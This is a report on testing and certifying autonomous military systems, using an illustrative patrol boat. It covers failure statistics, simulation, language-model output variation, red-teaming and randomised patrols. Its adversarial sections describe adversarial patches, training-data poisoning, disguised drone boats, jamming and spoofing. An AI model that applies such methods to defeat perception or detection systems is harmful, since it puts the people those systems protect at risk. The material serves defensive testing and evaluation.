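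Testers can use harbour records to learn how ordinary traffic behaves, but not how intruders will behave, because intruders choose their own conditions. Intruders therefore need separate tests.

Some claims are much quicker to test. To check that an alarm sounds ashore after 30 seconds without contact, the navy can have a computer cut the radio link every two minutes while the boat sits at the quay. The computer could make 2,995 cuts in about 100 hours, so the navy can reasonably demand a failure rate below 0.1% for the alarm and settle for 5% for detection. Some of the cuts should happen at sea, though, because a link that fades in and out behind a headland differs from one that goes dead at the quay.

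### Three assumptions that learned software strains

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions are representative and the system stays the same throughout.

Independent trials are harder to get from software than from hardware. In a 1993 NASA Langley Research Center paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and failures look random only because the inputs vary. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running the same approach 299 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

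The 299 approaches will differ, but those on the same day share the same haze and swell, and probably the same test craft. If whatever defeats the boat's camera tends to last all day, the navy has only 19 days' worth of evidence about it. Even after 19 days without a failure, such days could still make up about 15% of the total. Spreading the 299 approaches over 60 days would give better evidence but cost more.

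Representative conditions matter because the boat's failure rate depends on the mix of conditions it meets. Suppose it misses 0.5% of craft in ordinary light and 10.5% when the sun is low. If the sun is low on one approach in 20, the overall rate is 1%. In winter, when the sun is low on one approach in four, the same boat misses 3%. Engineers can often tell which conditions matter by reading hand-written rules, but they cannot do that with a classifier that learned from examples. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop for anything of a certain shade of red, whatever its shape. Trials on roads where only stop signs are that colour would never expose the mistake.

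The third assumption fails whenever somebody installs an update. Strictly, the count then goes back to zero, so a boat with monthly updates would need 19 days of testing every month. Engineers can shorten the retesting if they can show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour. This is easier to show for a change to the radio software than for a retrained classifier, because retraining may slightly change any of the classifier's outputs.

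Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to test, because they change without an update. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might keep it off passable ground. The Department says test results for such a system describe it only as it was when tested. A learning system may also lose what it had learned about rare but important situations because it seldom encounters them.

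### When failures have to be very rare

The zero-failure formula works well enough for a boat that is allowed to miss one craft in 100, but it is impractical for failures that must almost never happen. Civil aviation engineers knew this long before anyone tested driverless cars.

Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for flight-control computers, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10^10 hours on average between failures, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. A sound estimate requires more than one failure, so testing would take even longer.

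Butler and Finelli then examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could establish the first figure and calculate the second. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A long test can't establish independence either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. A boat's two classifiers may likewise share errors if they learned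 from the same photographs.

They concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or give up measuring very high reliability by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

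Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars were no worse on that measure.

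These figures are from 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Driverless taxi fleets have since driven far more, but much of that was with paying passengers aboard and with software that changed along the way. Those miles were supposed to inform the decision to put the cars into service, but they were driven after it was made.

Critics and admirers of the argument both tend to miss its limit. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND conclusion but says it holds if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Most proposals since have therefore been about finding other evidence. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, listed the RAND study's proposals as accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies.

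Kalra (2017), in testimony to a congressional subcommittee titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, suggested deploying vehicles in stages, starting with a small number and raising the cap once they had proved safe in use. She said there were promising ideas for proving safety at the time, but no accepted method. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from a similar position, that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and recommends mathematical proofs alongside physical tests.

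The navy can test the patrol boat's detection, reporting and link alarm directly, because it can tolerate failure rates high enough to show up in a few weeks or months of trials. But to show that the boat would collide with a passenger ferry less than once in 100,000 hours, it would need about 300,000 hours without such a collision, or 34 years with a single boat. For that claim, the navy has to rely mostly on something other than counting collisions, such as a hard limit on how close the boat may get to a ferry.

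### Getting more from a few live trials

Testers who can get 60 days at sea, but not 600, have several ways to learn more from the days they have. Most of these methods provide a different kind of knowledge from a failure count, and certifiers make a mistake when they treat the two as equivalent.

Designed experiments change several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose the navy suspects that craft size, speed, bearing, wave height, sun angle and background traffic all affect detection. Testing every combination of high and low settings for these six factors takes 64 runs. A well-chosen 16 will still show the separate effect of each factor, because each factor is high in eight runs and low in the other eight, so every run contributes to all six comparisons. Recording the distance at which the boat detects the craft, such as 2.1 kilometres, gives more information than recording only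 a pass.

With only 16 runs, however, some combined effects are impossible to tell apart. The results could look the same whether low sun matters only in choppy water or small craft are hard to see only at high speed. A few extra runs can settle the question, so the Department of Defense wants testing done in rounds that build on each other. The navy can use a designed experiment to find where the boat is weak, but it can't establish from 16 runs that failures are rare, or learn anything about a factor that nobody thought to vary.

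The department also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with what testers already believe. If the navy judged its earlier evidence to be worth 100 clean approaches, it would need only about 200 more to reach the 1% standard. Those 200 are enough if the judgement is right, but if the earlier evidence came from a different harbour, the navy would be counting 100 trials that it never ran.

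Simulation allows the most trials. A simulator that runs faster than real time might stage 100,000 approaches overnight, and if the boat detects every craft, the formula rules out a failure rate above 0.003% in the simulator. If the programmers left out glare on wet camera lenses, however, more runs would not show how often glare makes the boat miss a craft. The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much. It prefers simulators to be government-owned, so that they stay independent of the developer's goals, and to run the vehicle's actual software. But some decision software works properly only at normal speed, and speeding it up can make the results unrealistic.

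Testers validate a simulator by running the same approaches live and comparing the results. The department asks them to compare the spread as well as the average. Suppose the boat detects craft at an average of 2.6 kilometres in 40 live approaches, and the simulator gives the same average. The standard deviation, however, is 0.3 kilometres in the live results and 0.1 in the simulated ones. If both follow a bell curve, about 2 in 100 live detections will come too late, inside two kilometres, while practically none will in the simulator. The simulator therefore can't be used to test whether the boat detects craft in time.

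Forty live approaches also validate the simulator mainly for ordinary conditions, because most of them take place in those conditions. The navy most wants the simulator for rare situations, where it has the least live data to check the simulator against. Validation can be a good reason to trust a simulator between the points that testers have checked, but trusting it beyond those points requires more checks.

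Mixed tests, which defence testers call live, virtual and constructive, combine real and simulated elements. Live means real equipment in a real place, virtual means real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means simulated people operating simulated equipment. The Department of Defense suggests starting with mostly simulated elements and adding real ones as the system matures. The navy could have the real boat patrol the real entrance while a computer feeds false radar contacts into its planner and a real watch officer responds. This would be a cheap and safe way to examine the gap in the assurance case, where a second craft arrives while the boat is inspecting the first. It would test the planner's choice, the boat's handling and the officer's reaction. It could not show whether the radar would have detected the second craft, because the computer supplies that contact.

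Automated boundary search uses a simulator to find the conditions under which performance changes sharply. A program first tests scattered points. If detection is good with the sun 20 degrees above the horizon and poor at 5 degrees, the program tests angles in between until it finds the drop at, say, 11 degrees. Other tools flag individual results that lie far from the rest. The Department of Defense values these methods for components that nobody can fully explain, since the search needs only inputs and outputs. It also values them for choosing the conditions for live trials. In this example, the navy would test real craft with the sun at 9, 11 and 13 degrees.

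If the boat fails in 40 of the 100 cases the search program tests, its failure rate is not 40%, because the program selects cases likely to cause failure. If the search finds no failures, the boat may still fail in conditions that the program did not explore or that the simulator misrepresents.

A growth curve is a line fitted to a measure such as missed craft or wrong decisions across successive versions, to predict when the system will be good enough. It helps a programme manager judge progress. If the boat missed 12, 8 and 6 craft in 100 in three successive versions, the navy can see that it is improving and that a promise of 1 in 100 by next month is unlikely to be met. But the next version still needs its own trials, whatever the forecast. The Department of Defense notes that most growth models ignore changes in the environment, so if the third version went to sea in a calmer month,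 the weather may account for some of the improvement.

Butler and Finelli showed that growth curves work badly for very rare failures. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. They extended the line and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control requirement. Finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the line stays straight and that every repair is an improvement. Those assumptions are less safe for a retrained classifier, because the same update can make it better at recognizing jet skis and worse at recognizing dinghies.

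### When the same input gives different actions

The patrol boat's planner follows fixed rules, so identical inputs produce identical decisions. A system built on a language model may make different decisions from identical inputs. The model produces text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every candidate piece, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Operators can remove the randomness by having the software always pick the most likely piece, but the output may still vary.

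In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab turned the randomness off, gave a large Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks.

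A different word is harmless in a biography, but when an agent issues commands, it can be a different action that later steps build on. If an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of departing from its usual choice at each one, about 40% of its runs will include at least one departure. Many of those departures will not matter, but a tester has to look at them to find out which ones do.

Repeating an identical input is a waste of time for the boat's planner, but for an agent whose output varies from run to run, it is the only way to tell apart two systems with the same average. For example, an agent ashore that gets 90% of its summaries of shipping reports right might have a 10% chance of error on every set of reports, or it might always succeed on nine sets in ten and always fail on the tenth. A second attempt would often correct the first agent's errors but never the second's. Testers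 who run each set once will see about 90% in both cases. If they run each set eight times, the first agent will get all eight right on only 43% of the sets, and the second on 90%.

Repeats do have a price. If testers use m different situations and run each one r times, the uncertainty (the variance) in the average score is

B/m + W/(m × r),

where B measures how much scores differ between situations and W how much they differ between runs of the same situation. More repeats shrink only the second term. With a budget of 300 runs, 300 situations once each will give the best estimate of the average, while 30 situations ten times each will show how erratic the agent is. A sensible plan would run most situations once and repeat a smaller set, including those in which an error would do the most harm.

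Variation also makes it harder to notice that a system has changed. Suppose the agent gets 90 of 100 summaries right in March and 86 of 100 in April. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Testers would need about 1,000 runs in each month to have a good chance of detecting a true drop from 90% to 86%. That many runs is practical for software ashore but infeasible for any system that has to go to sea.

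Official guidance has been slow to deal with this. The Department of Defense said that testers of AI cannot readily generalise from particular results, partly because of unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in input. But in February 2025 it left the testing of generative AI to future editions of its guidance.

Engineers can remove some of the variation. When He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers came out the same, though the model ran more slowly. Testers can then replay a failure exactly and find its cause. This helps the watch officer less, because the agent ashore never receives quite the same reports twice, and when two choices are almost tied, a different time stamp can change which one the agent picks, just as a different batch size did.

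## Testing the system against an adversary

Random trials show how often the boat fails in the mix of conditions that testers happen to sample. An intruder picks the conditions. Suppose the boat fails in 0.1% of easy encounters and 5% of hard ones, such as a low craft in choppy water. (All figures for the boat are illustrative.) If nine encounters in ten are easy, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

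If an opponent can always create the hard case, the boat fails 5% of the time, more than eight times its average rate. In 14 attempts, that opponent has a 51% chance of getting past the boat at least once, compared with 8% at the average rate.

An average failure rate puts only a loose limit on the worst case. If the average is a and a condition makes up a fraction w of encounters, the failure rate in that condition can be as high as a/w. An average of 0.59% allows a failure rate of up to 5.9% in a condition that arises once in ten encounters and 59% in one that arises once in a hundred. The boat could fail every time in a condition that arises once in 200 encounters.

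The navy therefore has to test the hard cases separately. Completing 299 mixed approaches without a failure would rule out an average failure rate of 1%, but only about 30 of those approaches would be hard ones. To make the same claim against an opponent who always chooses choppy water, the navy needs 299 approaches in choppy water without a failure.

Published results show the same gap between average and worst case. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker computes to make image-recognition software overlook an object. They scored how well 11 detectors found people carrying such patches, with 100 being perfect. Without a defence, the detectors averaged 31. Two of the best defences, NutNet and PAD, raised the average to 77 and 76, but in the worst pairing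 of attack and detector, NutNet scored 56 and PAD 41. A third defence, Zmask, averaged 57 and fell to 6 in the worst case.

### Where an opponent can attack

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to build a team that tests military AI by attacking it. His diagram of a typical system marks eight points of attack, from the surroundings its sensors observe to the database of training images. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complained that testers had concentrated on the AI model and neglected the sensors, data links and everything else around it.

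For the patrol boat, the main kinds of attack and the corresponding measurements are:

| Attack | What it could do to the boat | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Cut the radio link, blind the radar or block satellite navigation | The level of interference at which each function fails, and how soon the officer gets an alarm |
| False navigation signals | Draw the boat off its post while the officer's screen shows it in place | How far the true and reported positions drift apart before the boat raises an alarm |
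| Decoys and camouflage | Lure the boat away, or let an intruder pass as a fishing boat | Minutes for which the entrance is unwatched, and the share of disguised craft that the boat labels harmless |
| Inputs crafted to mislead learned perception | Make the classifier overlook or mislabel a craft | Detection with and without the crafted pattern, for each type of craft, across distances, angles and light |
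| Corrupted training data | Teach the classifier to ignore craft with a certain marking | Performance on images from an independent source, and the share of training images whose origin the contractor can document |
| Intrusion into software or the supply chain | Alter reports or orders, perhaps through a tampered update | Which functions the intruder reaches, how soon defenders notice, and how long they need to restore clean software |

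Jamming is usually easy to notice because something stops working. False navigation signals are harder to notice, and corrupted training data is harder still. A classifier that has learned to ignore craft with a particular marking will perform normally on all others, so a high score on ordinary images is no evidence that the training data was clean.

An autonomous system has to diagnose an attack without an operator's help, and the Department of Defense admits that testers have few proven ways to check whether it can.

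### Jamming and deception in the field

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nearly all of them need a continuous link to a human operator, and most crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. This is a strong argument for autonomy, and drones in Ukraine already routinely use navigation aids and automatic target recognition. But a drone that no longer needs its operator depends more heavily on its own navigation and perception, which an opponent can also attack.

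Electronic warfare also affects long-range drones. Earlier in the war, Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relayed an estimate by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, covering two months. Some of those drones may have gone astray for other reasons, so 45% is a rough indication of jamming's success rate, not a measurement.

Success rates against an opponent also go out of date. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* gives Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones as 98% in February 2025 and as low as 80% in October. The share getting through rose from 2% to as much as 20% in eight months. These figures combine jamming with guns, missiles and interceptor drones, but a certifier who had approved the defence on February's evidence would still have badly overestimated its success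 rate by October.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that 17% of all the drones launched in December 2025 hit something. Counting only the strike types raises the figure to 28%, because many of the others were not built to strike. A monthly average can also be a poor guide to a single attack, since the rate ranged from about 5% in some of the largest attacks to 66% on 9 August 2025.

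Both sides keep adapting. Russia has fitted jammers to some of its one-way attack drones to disrupt the interceptors chasing them, with mixed early results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (May 2026). In February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* concluded that this was already weakening Russia's long-range attacks on Ukrainian supplies, and that Russian forces were looking for substitutes. So testers should cut off every outside service the boat uses, including commercial ones, and see what it can still do.

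There is much less field evidence on attacks against AI perception. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA has since begun paying for field tests, including under a two-year, $4 million contract that Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May. On present evidence, a navy with a limited budget should test its boat against jamming, false signals and ordinary disguise before testing it against computed patterns.

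### Fooling a camera

Houthi forces in the Red Sea have already successfully attacked ships with uncrewed boats disguised as local fishing boats, some with dummies aboard. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested how well a harbour's defenders could pick out such craft with a camera and a radar. He first tried adversarial patches on images of hostile craft. The patches hid the craft from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the camera's software. None of the 420 test configurations made the camera label a hostile craft as harmless.

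A craft that a patch hides from the camera still shows up on radar, so a simple rule can catch it by raising an alarm when the radar tracks something the camera does not detect. The rule fails against a drone boat disguised as a yacht, because both the camera and the radar detect a vessel. Building such a disguise requires no knowledge of the software. Testers who had studied only patches would have focused on the less dangerous attack.

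Reifschneider's remedy was to check whether a craft moves like the kind of vessel it appears to be. He took recorded tracks of real traffic and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. For apparent pleasure craft heading straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots, a limit on speed alone caught 12%, while a limit on how fast the craft closed on the target caught 94–95%. The speed limit was still worth keeping because it caught some fast craft that approached at an angle. An attacker who stayed under the closing-speed limit would need at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, though on some paths the defenders would get only about a minute's warning.

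Together the two checks also flagged 12.3% of innocent pleasure craft. A harbour with 80 such craft a day would get about ten false alarms daily. The study used ships' own position broadcasts instead of radar and included no sea trials, so it is better evidence of how the checks compare than of how either would perform at a particular anchorage.

Printed patterns can also fool detectors outside a computer. In *ARMOR* (2026), researchers put a printed patch on a car and filmed it from above. An ordinary detector's confidence that it was looking at a car fell to 0.01 out of 1. Conventional retraining raised it to 0.38, and a training method designed to resist patches raised it to 0.75. When the researchers used palm-sized toy cars to reproduce the blur of fast movement, the corresponding figures were 0.11, 0.23 and 0.59. The patch-resistant training clearly helped, but these figures are confidence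 scores, not detection rates, and filming a toy car indoors is very different from detecting a dinghy in spray.

The effect of a patch also depends heavily on where the camera is. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. Patches lost much of their effect by nine metres, and the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost head-on. Trials from a single position could therefore make the same detector look safe or unsafe, depending on the position chosen.

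An overall score can hide an attack aimed at one kind of target. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes an attack on equipment that recognises drones by their radio signals. The attackers concealed one model of drone, while detection of the other models worsened by at most 18.3%. The navy should therefore score dinghies, jet skis and fishing boats separately.

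### Running an adversarial campaign

The Department of Defense describes adversarial testing as a cycle in which testers probe the system, learn from the result and probe again. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual the department issued under its new name, the Department of War, requires a version of this cycle, "test-fix-test", in cyber testing of all the department's systems. The manual does not cover painted hulls or decoys, but most of its procedure carries over to them.

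**Threat model.** The navy writes down who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Under the manual, testers should cover both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. For the anchorage, the most likely might be a smuggler coming in on a fast dinghy, and the most dangerous might be a state jamming the radio link while two craft come in together. Operators, designers and people playing the attacker first work through the scenarios at a table to decide which are worth testing at sea.

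A finding that the boat resisted attack means little unless the navy also reports how much the attackers knew and spent. The navy might test the boat against three attackers: an outsider who can only watch it from the shore, one who has bought similar software, and one who has the full design. Each would get six weeks and a fixed sum. If only the third succeeds, keeping the design secret protects the boat, but only until the design leaks.

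Testers measure the boat's baseline performance without attacks on the same days and in the same waters as the attack tests. Otherwise they may attribute a drop in performance to the attackers when the weather caused it.

A red team is a group that plays the opponent and must be independent of the developers. The manual lets it move freely within the system and change its approach as it learns, within safety and legal limits. Testers must not leave out a component just because they already know it will fail. The navy could know that the radio is weak and still not know whether an attacker can use it to reach the boat's steering.

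**Scoring.** For each attack, testers record how much performance the boat kept and how much time and money the attack took. Bastian combines the three into one score for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C),

where P is performance under attack divided by performance without it, T and C are time and cost on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose a ground vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 8 under attack, so P is 0.4. If T is 0.5, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, R is 2.5. An attack with P at 0.1, T at 0.6 and C at 0.5 also scores 2.5, although it almost stops the vehicle. The score can help a programme manager track a red team's progress, but a certifier needs the three figures separately.

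Testers can also overestimate how often the most successful attack works. If the red team tries 20 variants ten times each and the best one works four times, some of that success is probably luck. Testing that variant alone in a new series of trials gives a fairer estimate.

Engineers fix the weakness in every copy of the boat, since all the copies share it. The fix also has to be fast enough to use at sea. PAD, a defence that nearly matched the best average in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, takes about 30 seconds to process an image. An intruder at 20 knots covers about 300 metres in that time.

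After the repair, the red team first repeats the old attack. If the boat withstands it 59 times in a row, the navy can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more against that attack. The red team then studies the repair and designs a new attack to get around it, as a real opponent would. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks adapted in this way could substantially bypass existing defences. The Department of War wants testers to confirm that a fix has not created a new vulnerability, and to reassess the system whenever its software, its suppliers or the threat changes.

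### When an attack partly succeeds

Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions differ from those expected. Resilience means continuing or recovering the mission after an attack partly succeeds or part of the system fails. A boat that keeps detecting craft through heavy jamming is robust. If it loses its radar, alerts the officer at once and restores the radar ten minutes later, it is resilient.

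*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) uses an imaginary network for emergency vehicles to show how to write resilience into requirements. Within 60 seconds of detecting a compromise, a vehicle's equipment must switch to a limited mode that still gets 90% of emergency communications through. Once defenders have dealt with the compromise, the equipment must try to restore full function within 15 minutes. Each requirement has a figure that a tester can check with a log and a clock.

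Three measures matter most for the patrol boat:

- Performance retained is the detection rate under attack divided by the rate without it.
- Time to report is how long the boat takes to tell the officer that its performance has dropped.
- Time to recover is how long it takes to return to normal.

Suppose an attack on the boat's sensors lasts 20 minutes. One design, boat A, retains 80% of its performance but gives no alarm, so it loses the equivalent of 4 minutes of watching (20% of 20 minutes). Boat B retains only 40% but raises an alarm after one minute, and the launch reaches the entrance two minutes later. If the launch's crew can watch as well as an undisturbed boat, boat B loses only 1.8 minutes (60% of three), which makes it the better sentry even though it is less robust.

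An opponent, however, will send the intruder in at the worst moment, just as the attack begins. If the boat was working properly until then, any craft it had not yet detected is at least two kilometres away, so the alarm must reach the officer within 74 seconds for the launch to arrive in time. Boat B meets that limit with 14 seconds to spare. Boat A never raises the alarm, so about one in five of the intruders it would normally catch gets through.

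To test this, the red team starts attacks at times the officer does not know, and testers time the alarm and the launch. Some attacks should leave the radio link intact, because the existing alarm for a lost link will not sound during them. Testers should also count false alarms, because an opponent who can set off the alarm at will could use it to draw the launch away from the south entrance.

### Attacks that nobody thought of

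A red team finds only the attacks that its members think of. If every attack fails, the team may have lacked imagination, and the result cannot prove that no attack would succeed. The Department of Defense accepts part of this objection, warning that assumptions about the adversary may be wrong and that hostile states hide their capabilities and deliberately mislead American observers.

Testers can avoid some of the problem by testing the effects of an attack instead of the attack itself. The Department of War allows "white cards", which let testers assume that a stage such as breaking in has succeeded. The navy could give the red team control of the boat's navigation computer and measure how soon anyone ashore notices. The result holds for every route into that computer, including routes that nobody has discovered, because a false position has far fewer possible consequences than causes.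 Reifschneider's motion checks have the same advantage, since they work the same way whether the intruder fooled the camera with paint, a false cabin or a computed pattern.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which guarantees that a patch cannot hide certain objects and reduces performance on ordinary images by less than 1%. The guarantee covers even unforeseen attacks within the limit, but the limit itself depends on what kinds of attack people anticipate. Zheng and colleagues point out that such proofs assume a certain size and number of patches. A proof about small patches therefore does not apply to a repainted hull.

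The navy can also estimate how many weaknesses its red teams miss. Suppose two teams work separately. The first finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all weaknesses. If so, its 10 are about half of the total, which is therefore about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Teams with similar training will tend to overlook the same things, so four is probably too low. The second team should therefore include people from outside the first team's profession, such as a local fisherman.

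The Department of Defense recommends continuing to red-team the boat and monitoring its performance after it enters service. By then, real opponents will also be looking for weaknesses, and a red team that studies their attempts can rely less on imagined attacks.

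## When predictable behaviour helps the opponent

The navy's assurance case requires the patrol boat to stay at least 50 metres from any craft that it is not inspecting. (All figures for the boat are again illustrative.) This rule is easy to test and prevents collisions, but it also lets an opponent steer the boat. A fishing boat that keeps drifting towards the patrol boat can push it off its post, even though the patrol boat is complying fully with its certificate. If engineers have also forbidden the patrol boat to leave its post, it has to break one of the two rules, and an opponent can find out which one by sending a craft towards it.

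An opponent can trick a system by exploiting what it predictably does, without breaking into it. Scharre (2016) called this "behavioral hacking" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. Danks told Increment that such tricks will almost certainly exist for any complex weapon, however well its makers protect its computers.

### Predictable to whom?

The people who approve and command a system have good reasons to want it to behave predictably. Testers cannot try every situation, so they need the system's behaviour in the cases they try to indicate how it will behave in the rest. Predictability also matters to lawyers. According to *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, the drafters of the law of war assumed that commanders understand a weapon well enough to answer for its misuse. The ICRC (2019),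 the Red Cross body that promotes that law, argued that autonomous weapons have unpredictable consequences because the user does not know exactly what they will strike, or when.

Some unpredictability is part of what armed forces mean by autonomy. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* reproduces NATO's definitions, which describe an automated system as one that follows set rules to "a predictable outcome" and an autonomous system as one that follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action".

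*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its task, compared with its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions in the field. If the patrol boat detects 95 of every 100 craft month after month, as it did in trials, it is technically predictable. If the watch officer can also say which of two approaching dinghies it will inspect first, it is operationally predictable. A boat can have one property without the other. A boat that picks its waiting position at random may still detect craft very consistently, and a boat that never moves may have an erratic radar.

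Operational predictability also depends on who is doing the predicting. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that it is not a fixed quality that anyone can measure once and for all, because it varies with the observer's understanding and with the surroundings. For the patrol boat, the main observers need different things:

- The certifier needs to know how often the boat will fail and what harm it could do.
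- The watch officer needs to know where the boat is today and what it will do if the radio fails.
- A ferry captain needs to know that it will give way.
- An intruder wants to know which entrance will be unguarded when he gets there.

Only the last of these is worth hiding, and the navy can hide it without making the boat less predictable to the ferry captain.

### A patrol game

Suppose the crewed launch is under repair for a month. The boat has to protect both entrances alone, and can guard only one at a time. The anchored ships lie close to the north entrance, so an intruder who gets through there does three units of damage, against one unit at the south entrance. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the boat always stops an intruder at the entrance it is guarding. The navy's losses are:

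| | Intruder comes by the north | Intruder comes by the south |
|---|---|---|
| Boat guards the north | 0 | 1 |
| Boat guards the south | 3 | 0 |

If the boat always guards the north, the intruder will learn this and come by the south, so the navy loses 1. If the boat always guards the south, the intruder will come by the north, so the navy loses 3. The best fixed patrol is therefore to guard the north, with a loss of 1.

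Now let the boat choose by lot each day, guarding the north with probability q. An intruder who comes by the north gets through with probability 1 − q, for an average loss of 3(1 − q). One who comes by the south gets through with probability q, for an average loss of q. He will choose whichever is larger, so the navy does best by making them equal:

3(1 − q) = q, which gives q = 3/4.

Either way, the average loss is then 0.75, a quarter less than under the fixed patrol. The weighting matters because choosing by a fair coin would leave the north open half the time and raise the average loss to 1.5.

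The intruder can know that q is three-quarters without gaining anything. The navy could print the figure in the harbour newsletter, and he would still do 0.75 units of damage on average. What it has to protect is each day's draw. If he learns that too, he always goes where the boat is not. On three days in four the boat is in the north and he does one unit of damage in the south. On the fourth day he does three in the north. The average is

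3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5,

which is worse than the fixed patrol. If the draw leaks with probability L, the average loss is

0.75 × (1 − L) + 1.5 × L = 0.75 × (1 + L).

If the boat guards the north three days in four, the average loss reaches 1 when L, the chance of a leak, is one third. Above that, the navy should stop randomising and keep the boat in the north. A compromise, such as guarding the north nine days in ten, doesn't change the threshold. When q, the probability of guarding the north, is at least three-quarters, the average loss is 3L + (1 − 3L)q. This rises with q if L is below one third, so three-quarters is best, and falls with q if L is above one third, so guarding the north every day is best.

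The benefit of randomising depends on how similar the entrances are in value. If they are worth a and b, with a the larger, the best lottery has an expected loss of ab/(a + b), which doubles if the opponent learns the draw. Randomising therefore does worse than a fixed patrol once the chance of a leak exceeds b/a. With equal entrances, the lottery halves the loss, and even a certain leak leaves the navy no worse off than a fixed patrol. With entrances worth 10 and 1, the lottery cuts the loss only from 1 to 0.91, and a 10% chance of a leak cancels the gain.

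The game also assumes that the intruder cannot see the boat before he commits. If he can watch the north entrance, he can learn the result of a daily draw, so the boat has to draw again while he is on his way. Suppose his run from beyond visual range takes 30 minutes, so the boat draws every 30 minutes, and the boat takes 10 minutes to cross between the entrances. It will change entrances after three draws in eight, leaving both unguarded for an average of 3.75 minutes in every 30, or an eighth of the time. This is enough to cancel much of the benefit.

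### Randomised patrols in service

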